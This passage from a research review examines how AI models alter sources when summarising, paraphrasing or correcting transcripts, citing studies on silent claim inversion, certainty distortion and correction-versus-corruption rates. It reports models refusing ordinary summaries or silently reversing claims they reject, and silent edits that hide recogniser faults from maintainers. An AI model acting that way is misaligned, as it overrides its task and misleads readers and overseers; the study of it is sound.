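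Liu and colleagues also broke the summaries into small claims and checked them against outside sources. On a scale where 1 is perfect, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. Some earlier studies, which counted everything absent from the source as a hallucination, had found models more accurate than people. Liu and colleagues argue that people more often add true context on purpose, while models more often make things up. In science news, where the instructions encouraged writers to explain technical terms, human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the source, but not when the check included outside knowledge.

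### When the source itself is wrong

Suppose a patient should receive 5 mg of a drug, and an intermediary summarises the note that records the dose.

| Note | Summary keeps the dose | Summary changes the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Right: "5 mg" | "5 mg", which is true | "50 mg", a new error |
| Wrong: "50 mg" | "50 mg", the old error passed on | "5 mg", a silent correction, or "15 mg", a second error |

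A faithfulness score works well when the note is right, because a summary that agrees with the note is then also true. If the note says "50 mg" when the correct dose is 5 mg, a summary that repeats "50 mg" gets full marks, while "5 mg" and "15 mg" both count as failures. A summary that says "50 mg, which looks ten times too high" is the most likely to protect the patient, but it may also count as a failure if the scoring rules forbid added comments.

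In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes, 50 contain wrong doses. An intermediary that copies every dose scores 100% for faithfulness but passes on 50 unmarked errors. A second intermediary copies the 950 correct doses and writes "wrongly recorded as" before each wrong one. If strict scoring rules count this label as unfaithful, the second intermediary scores 95%, and a tester who looks only at the score will choose the first.

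### A test with matched true and false documents

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what models do when a source contradicts what they have learned. The dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents, with an average document length of 264 words. Both documents in a pair use the same template to present a claim as the finding of a large study by many institutions, and only the claim differs. For example, one might report that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

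The claims fall into three groups. The safety group has 386 pairs on health, scientific misinformation and social stereotypes. Another 248 pairs concern plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 serve as a control and concern contested moral, political and scientific questions, on which Zahraei and colleagues expected models to hold no firm view.

Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 models for one-sentence summaries. Some of the 22 were checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different stages of its training. A judge model then gave each summary one of eight labels, two of which count as faithful. On a sample of 100 summaries, its division into faithful and unfaithful matched the majority vote of five people every time, though all 100 came from one model. The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

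> gap = faithful share for claims the model accepts − faithful share for claims it rejects

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of the accepted claims faithfully and 66.7% of the rejected ones. That gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest of the 22, and the smallest was 3.8. Nearly every model did well on the accepted claims, so an inability to summarise doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps averaged 30.7 points for safety claims, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and about zero for the contested questions.

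The gap tended to widen with model size. It grew from 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 26.1 in the version with 70 billion. But of the Tulu 3 models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, the larger had the smaller gap, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had smaller gaps than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Zahraei and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they call it a reverse scaling law.

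The effect also appears outside summaries. When asked to copy out the study's conclusion in the document's own words, most open models showed small gaps, but Claude's gap rose to 45.4 points.

### Where the habit comes from

The Tulu 3 developers released copies of their models from each stage of post-training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). After a later stage of reinforcement learning, it was 31.4.

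The kind of failure also changed. Zahraei and colleagues use "silent inversion" for a summary that reverses the claim without any hint that it has. In the same model's safety group, silent inversions rose from 6.2% of summaries after fine-tuning to 46.9% after DPO, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The 46.9% rate of silent inversion comes from runs that began with the line "You are a helpful assistant." Without that line, the rate was 27.2%, and many more summaries openly called the claim false. The gap fell only from 31.2 to 27.9 points, so a tester who tracked only the gap would have missed a large change in what readers could see.

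Zahraei and colleagues tested the role of safety training by training their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without safety-related examples. After DPO, the safety gap was 40.4 points with those examples and 32.9 without them. They conclude that safety data is a primary driver, but most of the gap remained without it. In these runs, supervised fine-tuning had produced nearly half of the overall gap before DPO.

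The Tulu 3 reward model, a program that rates answers during training, scored the faithful answer higher than the unfaithful one in 97.4% of pairs about contested questions and in 78.6% of safety pairs. For plain factual falsehoods the figure was 23.1%, so it usually gave the higher score to the answer that misreported the document. The answers in these pairs came from fixed templates. With summaries written by models, the difference on safety claims was too small to be significant.

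### Reasoning first, and real posts

Each model also summarised the documents after writing out its reasoning. Zahraei and colleagues report that reasoning amplifies the problem, and it did widen Llama 70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But the gap narrowed in five of the 22 checkpoints, including Claude. Claude's faithfulness fell on both rejected claims, to 10.3%, and accepted claims, to 42.4%, so the gap barely changed, at 32.1 points, and would not show the decline on its own.

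Models also differed in how much their reasoning disclosed. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, Claude argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy before declining to report it faithfully. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure and style, then altering the claim without mentioning whether it was true. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. But a checker who reads the reasoning and knows that the task was to summarise can catch Claude's pattern much more easily than GPT-4o's.

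The paired documents are artificial, so Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation to summarize. Without written reasoning, the models summarized 37.2% to 45.7% of posts unfaithfully. Every model improved with written reasoning, and the range fell to 16.8% to 41.8%. Silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 summaries. Most of the unfaithful summaries written without reasoning were hedged.

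Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models soften the claim in a casual post, instead of reversing it, because the post states it less forcefully than a research announcement would. The test had no true posts for comparison, so it doesn't justify their claim that the rates are a lower bound on how often models override claims they reject. Models may also write "The author claims that..." about true posts, since it is an ordinary way to summarise a Reddit post.

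### Ranking the eight behaviours by detectability

FaithConflict scores how accurately a summary reports its source. Its rules are reasonable for that purpose but poorly suited to helping readers notice that the source is wrong. The table ranks the eight behaviours by how much each would help someone who sees only the summary of a document containing the false claim about infants sleeping on their stomachs.

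| Rank | Behaviour | Example | FaithConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate disclaimer | "The study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Pass |
| 2 | Added correction | "The study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, back sleeping is safer." | Fail |
| 3 | Editorial label | "The study falsely claims that stomach sleeping is safest." | Fail |
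| 4 | Recasting as fiction | "A hypothetical study finds stomach sleeping safest." | Fail |
| 5 | Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | Fail |
| 6 | Hedging | "The study claims that stomach sleeping is safest." | Fail |
| 7 | Plain faithful report | "The study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest." | Pass |
| 8 | Silent inversion | "The study confirmed that back sleeping is safest." | Fail |

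The separate disclaimer ranks first because it keeps the claim, states the doubt and makes clear whose doubt it is. Adding "however" conveys nearly as much, but a reader may think the study itself made the correction. Adding "falsely" warns the reader without giving a reason. Recasting the document as fiction signals that something is odd but misdescribes the source.

A refusal contains no claim to assess, but a reader who needs the information has to go back to the document. Hedging is a form of certainty distortion, and "claims" is such a common reporting verb that many readers won't take it as a warning. The scoring instructions are inconsistent about the verb, giving it as an example of a failure but also using it in their example of a passing disclaimer.

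A plain faithful report doesn't flag the error, but a knowledgeable reader can still catch it, whereas silent inversion removes it from the text. The sentence about back sleeping leaves the reader with a true belief about infants but a false one about the study, because it cites as evidence a finding that nobody made.

Six of the eight behaviours count as failures, though five of those six help a reader more than a faithful report does. Models that behave very differently can therefore have similar faithfulness rates. In the safety group, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model after DPO reported 36.3% of the false claims faithfully, and Claude about 42%. Tulu's main failure was silent inversion, at 46.9%. Claude inverted only 1.3% of the time and refused 46.6% of the time, and its refusals would let readers know that they were missing something. Zahraei and colleagues make a similar comparison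 and publish the full breakdown for this reason.

The ranking assumes that warnings are more common on false claims than on true ones. GPT-4o's editorial labels fit this assumption, and appeared on 5.2% of the false or rejected claims and none of the 940 accepted ones. Claude's warning, which was to recast documents as fiction, gave almost no information about whether a claim had been rejected. When Claude reasoned first, it recast 36.7% of the documents with rejected claims and 30.9% of those with accepted claims. These rates give a d′ of about 0.16 if treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

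### Remedies for unfaithful summaries

Zahraei and colleagues first instructed models to report only what the document contained and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". This raised faithfulness on rejected claims by a median of 8.8 percentage points across 15 models, and by 17.5 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still sometimes inverted a claim. When a document asserted that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o wrote that the study had refuted this.

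The paper counts five of the 15 models as harmed by the instruction, though its figures show four losses and one model with no change. The largest loss was 6.6 points, in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Much of this model's faithfulness on social stereotypes had come from repeating the claim and adding a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned disclaimers, and faithfulness on those claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. It had removed the behaviour ranked most useful above. An intermediary's instructions should forbid changes to the claim but allow a separate note.

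Retraining worked better. Zahraei and colleagues built 1,119 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a claim the model rejects. They then reran only the DPO stage of training for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, and faithfulness on accepted claims rose slightly. They did not measure whether retraining made the model less safe or less capable. Training on these pairs also does not reward text for being easy to check, which is the aim of prover-verifier training.

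They also found a direction in the internal activity of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 along which the true and false versions of a document differed. Shifting the activity along this direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 cases. One end of the direction corresponds to phrases such as "according to", and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". Pushing a model away from the second group might also remove words that alert readers to a problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

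### When correcting is the job

A summariser goes beyond its instructions if it alters a claim, but a model that cleans up speech transcripts is told to find and fix mistakes, so its output need not match the raw transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken. This rate can fall even if the model introduces many new errors, provided it fixes more than it adds.

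Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two for any step that takes in an answer and returns another. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that become right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If p₀ is the share right before the step and p₁ the share right after it, then

> p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

The first term on the right is the gain from repairs, and the second is the loss from damage. The step helps overall only if

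> c > γ × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)

A corrector that improves a poor upstream system's output can make a good system's output worse. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate for accuracy to improve. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high, so a corrector that breaks 5% of right answers would have to fix 95% of the wrong ones to break even.

In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading solutions from Mistral, a weaker model. The second time, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Accuracy would have fallen even if Llama had corrected all 81 errors. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its wrong answers and changed only 10 right ones to wrong.

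A tester can't work out from totals alone how often a step corrupts right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. Reitich looks at published results in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 word problems and the number right fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrupted eight answers and corrected none, or corrupted 17 and corrected all nine wrong ones. To find out which, a tester has to compare each answer before and after the review.

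### Repair and damage in speech transcripts

Kudryavtsev and colleagues, whose text-only corrector turned a garbled drug name into "oxycontin", made the same separation word by word:

> fall in error rate = repaired words − damaged words + extra words removed

Each term is a share of the words spoken. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own drafts. It also corrected the output of separate speech recognisers, with and without the recording. This table shows what adding the recording changed. The middle columns are in percentage points.

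| Recordings | Words repaired | Words damaged | Correct transcripts broken, without → with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | +0.09 | −1.31 | 18.1% → 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | +0.95 | −0.18 | 4.0% → 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | +1.25 | −0.71 | 13.8% → 6.9% |

On medical dictation, a model correcting the transcript from text alone repaired 2.06% of the words spoken, but new errors offset the repairs and the overall error rate hardly changed. When the model also had the audio, it repaired 3.31%. In one clip, the speech recogniser had written "see you soon" where the speaker said "seizure". The phrase has no visible misspelling, and the model corrected it only when it had the audio. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, since the text-only instructions forbade some edits that the audio instructions encouraged.

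Access to the audio doesn't guarantee that a model will preserve correct transcripts. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, had the recordings too and still introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts in the two collections where it did worst.

The formula misses a kind of change that matters for detectability. Replacing one wrong word with another counts as neither repair nor damage, so the change from "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" doesn't appear in any term. The synthetic recordings show signs of similar changes. Text-only correction of the recogniser's output lowered the share of wrong words from 3.79% to 3.26%, but raised the share of wrong characters from 0.79% to 1.23%. The two figures come from slightly different sets of clips. They are consistent with a model that swaps whole words, leaving fewer errors that look like misspellings and more that look like other words.

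Correction can do much more good when the upstream system is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) studied West Frisian, a language spoken by about 400,000 people in the Netherlands. They gave GPT-5.1 a speech recogniser's five best guesses for each sentence. The word error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9% on public recordings. It fell from 21.1% to 13.8% on new recordings of texts that had never been online, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Both results are better than always picking the most accurate of the five guesses.

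Even here, GPT-5.1 introduced 422 errors on the public recordings while fixing 1,751, or about one new error for every four fixed. On the new recordings, it made 54.9% of sentences better and 7.5% worse.

In one sentence, the recogniser's five guesses gave the same word variously as "mat", "moat" and "hat". GPT-5.1 wrote "mar", which was right but appeared in none of the guesses. The disagreement among the guesses showed that the recogniser was unsure of the word. The corrected sentence leaves out that evidence, and would have done so even if "mar" had been wrong.

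Asking a model to look for errors before it edits can limit unwanted changes. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, found that GPT-4o with a one-line instruction sometimes tidied a speaker's grammar, added text or refused the task. In their method, the model first decides whether a transcript contains an error and leaves it alone if not. Otherwise it locates the suspect word, considers how it sounds, lists alternatives and picks one. If the reasoning fails a final check, the original stays. On a collection of Mandarin recordings, this cut the character error rate by up to 21%, but inserted characters that nobody had spoken rose from about 0.1% of the text to 0.2%.

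### Fewer errors, but more that nobody notices

Even Reitich's two rates don't measure whether the remaining errors are visible. Suppose a recogniser produces 1,000 words, 100 of them wrong. Of those, 80 are obvious nonsense that a checker always catches, and 20 are plausible words that it always misses. The intermediary fixes 60 of the nonsense words, turns 15 into plausible wrong words, and leaves five alone. It fixes none of the 20 plausible errors and turns nine of the 900 correct words into plausible wrong ones.

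| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 100 | 49 |
| Wrong words the checker catches | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong words nobody catches | 20 | 44 |

Correcting the transcript raises accuracy from 90% to 95.1% but more than doubles the number of undetected errors. The raw transcript still leads to a better final text if a typist can replay the recording and fix 80 nonsense words in a few minutes. The corrected version is better when nobody was going to check.

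### Correct repairs that nobody sees

A rule against silent correction is hardest to defend when the correction is right. In another of the medical recordings, the speaker said "Forxiga", a diabetes drug, and the draft had "forxa". Without the audio, the corrector changed this to "forxiga", which gives a pharmacist reading the transcript the right drug name. With the audio, the corrector left "forxa" unchanged, so the more cautious method served this reader worse.

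There is a practical case for making such repairs without comment, because most are trivial. In Kudryavtsev and colleagues' medical drafts, 77 of the 182 extra words were halves of terms such as "post operative" that are written as one word in the reference transcript. Noting every correction would make a note about a drug hard to find. A reader who only wants a usable transcript has good reason to prefer clean text.

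The people who maintain the recogniser, though, need to see its errors, just as the technician needs to know about the thermometer that read 370 °C. If the intermediary changes every "forxa" to "forxiga" before anyone sees it, nobody reports the fault. Adding that one brand name to the recogniser's vocabulary might fix it permanently, but the engineers don't know the name is missing. They only get complaints about errors too hard for the intermediary to repair, so their picture of what is wrong is distorted. In the West Frisian test, someone judging the recogniser from the corrected public transcripts would have seen about a third fewer errors than it made.

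The clinic also comes to depend on the repair without knowing it. Suppose it switches to a cheaper intermediary that doesn't recognise the drug's name. "Forxa" then starts appearing in every affected transcript at once, and the engineers will probably blame the new model for a fault that the recogniser has had for years.

Silent corrections also leave readers unable to tell a right repair from a wrong one. The same corrector produced "Forxiga" and "oxycontin", and both are real drug names, spelled correctly. Marking edited words would at least show where the model had intervened, though how much that would help varies. Hao and colleagues' counts imply that on the public recordings at least 19% of GPT-5.1's edits were wrong, against at most about 8% of the words it left alone, so readers could have used the marks to find the riskier words. On the new recordings the figures were about 16% and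 13%, so marks would have helped little.

The reader and the maintainer can receive different texts. The reader can have the clean transcript, with marks only on edits to names, doses, numbers and negations. The maintainer can have the raw output and a list of every change, grouped so that 200 instances of "forxa" take up one line. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and, in medicine, the privacy risk of keeping a second copy. Both people benefit when a repair is correct, and the maintainer can trace and reverse it if it is wrong.

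An ordinary program can line up the original and reformatted versions of a transcript word by word and list the differences, so the intermediary doesn't have to report its own edits. In a summary, almost every word differs from the source, so the same program would mark nearly everything and a reversed claim would be hard to spot. Finding it requires a checker that compares meanings or an intermediary that discloses what it changed, but GPT-4o's reasoning often didn't mention the claims the model had altered.

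## Hedges, caveats and limits lost in rewriting

An intermediary can keep every fact in a claim and still change how certain it sounds. One radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When the open model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it stated that the disease was the cause. A clinician who reads only the paraphrase has no reason to consider other causes.

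*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls such changes certainty distortion. The term covers any meaningful change in expressed certainty during a rewrite meant to preserve meaning, whether or not the claim is true.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c stand for how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change for one rewrite is

> δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

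A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The certainty distortion (CD) of a whole set of rewrites is the share that changed in either direction:

> CD = rewrites with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all rewrites

Earlier programs scored each text separately and gave nearly all of them high scores, which barely distinguished fairly certain texts from very certain ones. Belem and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts without knowing which was the original. It chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders. If its two answers contradicted each other, the pair counted as a tie.

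To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of the same kind. They agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's answer better than a typical annotator does, but readers often disagree about whether certainty has changed at all. The measure also counts slight changes, so some of the "distorted" rewrites would seem fine to many readers.

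### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. In plain paraphrases of the scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of outputs changed in certainty. When the models rewrote the findings as newspaper reporting, 44.3% to 75.3% did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest rates, tended to drop the hedges and use phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Radiology sentences changed in certainty less often, at 12.5% to 38.3%.

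Belem and colleagues cite studies of press releases, news and social media, going back to 2009, which suggest that human writers overstate around 30% of scientific findings. The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the human news sentences paired with the findings in this test, about half the lowest rate for a model. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because journalists had more context and different aims. It may also favour the journalists because the test used only pairs with high scores for matching information, which could have excluded some of the worst human distortions.

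Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. There were exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology sentences. Results for larger models, which Belem and colleagues tested on news rewriting, also complicate the idea of a general bias towards certainty. The last column here is the difference between the first two:

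| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The largest Claude model distorted the certainty of claims much less than the smallest, but the full GPT-5.4 changed it as often as the nano version and mostly made claims weaker. On radiology paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better.

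Each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but more radiology sentences became more certain as the paraphrasing continued. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while decreases in certainty stayed nearly flat. This may be because the radiology sentences started with about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word as the scientific findings, so there were more to lose.

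The cause seems to differ from that of the reversed claims Zahraei and colleagues studied, where models misreported what they rejected. Belem and colleagues asked the models what they believed about each scientific finding and found no meaningful relation between those beliefs and the changes in certainty. Models may instead have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, such as the confident tone of science news, or acquired a preference for decisive answers during post-training, but the experiments don't show which.

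### Whole clinical documents

A model has little reason to drop anything when it rewrites a single sentence. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three models on 1,200 whole clinical documents. A program had extracted 9,184 statements from them, such as "possible pneumonia", and sorted these into five levels of certainty. The models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. When a condition still appeared in the new text, its original level of certainty was kept only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases, the model had removed the wording that expressed certainty, and the condition now read as a definite fact.

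These figures reflect more than lost hedges. More than a third of the statements were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of the program's extractions correct. The models also left out about half of the conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 left out about two-thirds in its versions for patients.

The models could recognise hedges better than they preserved them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a single statement and asked how certain the statement was, the model was right 78% of the time. Scores on a standard text-similarity measure were around 82% in every condition, so a developer relying on it would have seen no sign that hedges weren't being preserved.

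### Instructions that repair only the average

Asking models to preserve certainty helps, but not enough. When Du and colleagues added instructions to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of certainty levels preserved rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, but reached only 63% at best. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The models then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so they no longer leaned towards certainty on average.

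An intermediary that adds as many hedges as it removes can still make errors harder to detect, because both changes can weaken the link between hedges and wrong claims. Suppose 100 wrong claims and 100 right ones go through an intermediary, and 80 of the wrong claims and 20 of the right ones have hedges. A reader who flags every hedged claim has a d′ of 1.68. If the intermediary removes a fifth of the hedges at random and adds hedges to a fifth of the plain claims, the text still contains 100 hedges, but 68 are on wrong claims and 32 on right ones, and d′ falls to 0.94. As with Reitich's correction and corruption rates, the totals don't show the damage, so a tester has to compare the certainty of each claim before and after rewriting.

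### Claims that become too broad

A rewrite can also keep the certainty of a finding but drop the limits on where it applies. In one trial, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body-mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, which would have given a reader the main reasons to ask whether the result holds for longer treatment or against another drug.

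The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

- a finding about particular people becomes a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events"
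- a result in the past tense moves into the present
- a description becomes a recommendation

Experts had also summarized 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). When broad conclusions are common, the ratio of probabilities is smaller than the odds ratio, so the frequent reading "nearly five times as likely" overstates the difference. If 40 of 100 expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 76 of 100 model summaries, less than twice as many. The experts were writing for other specialists, so they probably set a higher standard than a press office would.

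Broadening a claim doesn't always hide an error. Changing "surgery was associated with" to "surgery is associated with" counts as broadening, though few readers would treat the past tense as a warning. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions.

Results varied widely between models, all of which date from early 2025 or before. Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were, whereas ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Naming what the model must keep seems better than a general demand for accuracy.

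Studies also disagree about whether making output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased certainty distortion in all the models they tested. The two studies used different models and measured different changes, so a developer would have to test for both kinds of change.

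### How readers take broad and hedged claims

Dropping a limit matters only if it changes what readers think. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". In pooled ratings from people and models, the generics scored about a third of a point higher than the other two forms on five-point scales of how widely the conclusions applied.

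Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics, which are claims that don't state how many cases they cover, more narrowly than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them more broadly than laypeople and also rated them much more credible. Someone who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues may therefore expect readers to supply limits that a patient, or a model checking the text, won't. When asked which wording best reports a typical result, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests", while ChatGPT-5 most often chose the generic with no qualifier.

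Hedges had only a small effect on belief. Hedged claims scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than generics, and past-tense claims scored 0.05 higher. We also can't tell from the ratings whether hedges help readers find errors, because Peters and colleagues didn't include false claims for comparison. If hedges just make readers slightly more doubtful of everything, removing them would make readers object a little less often, but wouldn't make them worse at telling false claims from true ones.

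### Editing that smooths more than the grammar

Lost hedges are part of a wider tendency of models to make text more uniform. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the expert comments the students had received. The students had made small revisions in various directions, but the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

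Abdulhai and colleagues measured these shifts with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings also respond to style, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed, but individual edits can show that it did. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Asked only to fix the grammar, a Claude Haiku model removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. This made the conclusion firmer and left it without support. A careful reader might notice that the new sentence makes no sense, but couldn't tell without the original that the model had introduced the error.

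Even minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, as impersonal prose replaced first-person accounts. That matters to a checker because "I saw" and "I was told" show where a claim came from.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access. This is weaker evidence than the term "randomised trial" suggests, because the researchers assigned access at random but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. An essay that takes no side also differs from a firm opinion that an editor has softened. Abdulhai and colleagues show that models change meaning while editing, but they didn't test whether the changes make mistakes harder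 to find.

### Do hedges mark errors?

A hedge helps readers find errors only if hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Otherwise, deleting every hedge misrepresents the writer's confidence but doesn't make errors harder to detect.

The direct test is to group claims by their hedge and count how many are right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a model's confidence when it uses a phrase such as "probably" as the accuracy of the answers that contain that phrase. The best figures for hedges that models write unprompted come from Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

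Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11.1% of their right ones. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.54. About 44% of all the answers were wrong, which leaves a reader with 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is right, and knowing whether an answer contains a hedge removes only 0.02 bits. An intermediary that deleted every hedge from these answers would do little damage, because the models had already stated most of their errors without hedging.

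When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from questions, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers, but the models didn't hedge their wrong answers significantly more often. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that reports a model's own knowledge separately from what a document says. For both models tested, accuracy fell as the model's stated certainty fell. But one of them, a Qwen model, included no hedge in 67% of its answers, so readers couldn't tell how reliable most of its answers were.

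The same hedge can also reflect different levels of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets and estimated each model's confidence by checking how often its repeated answers contradicted each other. The confidence behind a phrase stayed fairly steady within one dataset but varied more between datasets. Different phrases also often stood for nearly the same confidence.

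Models seemed to rank phrases consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. Changing "probably" to "possibly" in model-written text may therefore matter less than deleting the word. However, the study measured how consistent the models were, which doesn't show whether they were right.

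Hedges that people write may be more reliable. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" has usually seen something ambiguous, and such findings are probably right less often than firm ones. Belem and colleagues and Du and colleagues show that models remove hedges from medical text, but neither group compared the hedged findings with what the patient turned out to have. Removing hedges could plausibly lead people to miss errors, but this effect is unmeasured.

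### Do checkers catch fewer errors?

None of these experiments gave people the original hedged text and a rewritten version and counted the errors they caught in each. Two come close, one by adding hedges for human readers and the other by shortening text for a model.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person describes a puzzle piece to an AI model, which picks a piece and places it on a board the person can't see. The study's 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the model had chosen correctly. With the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones.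 That gives a d′ of about 1.0 if every placement they didn't accept counts as flagged.

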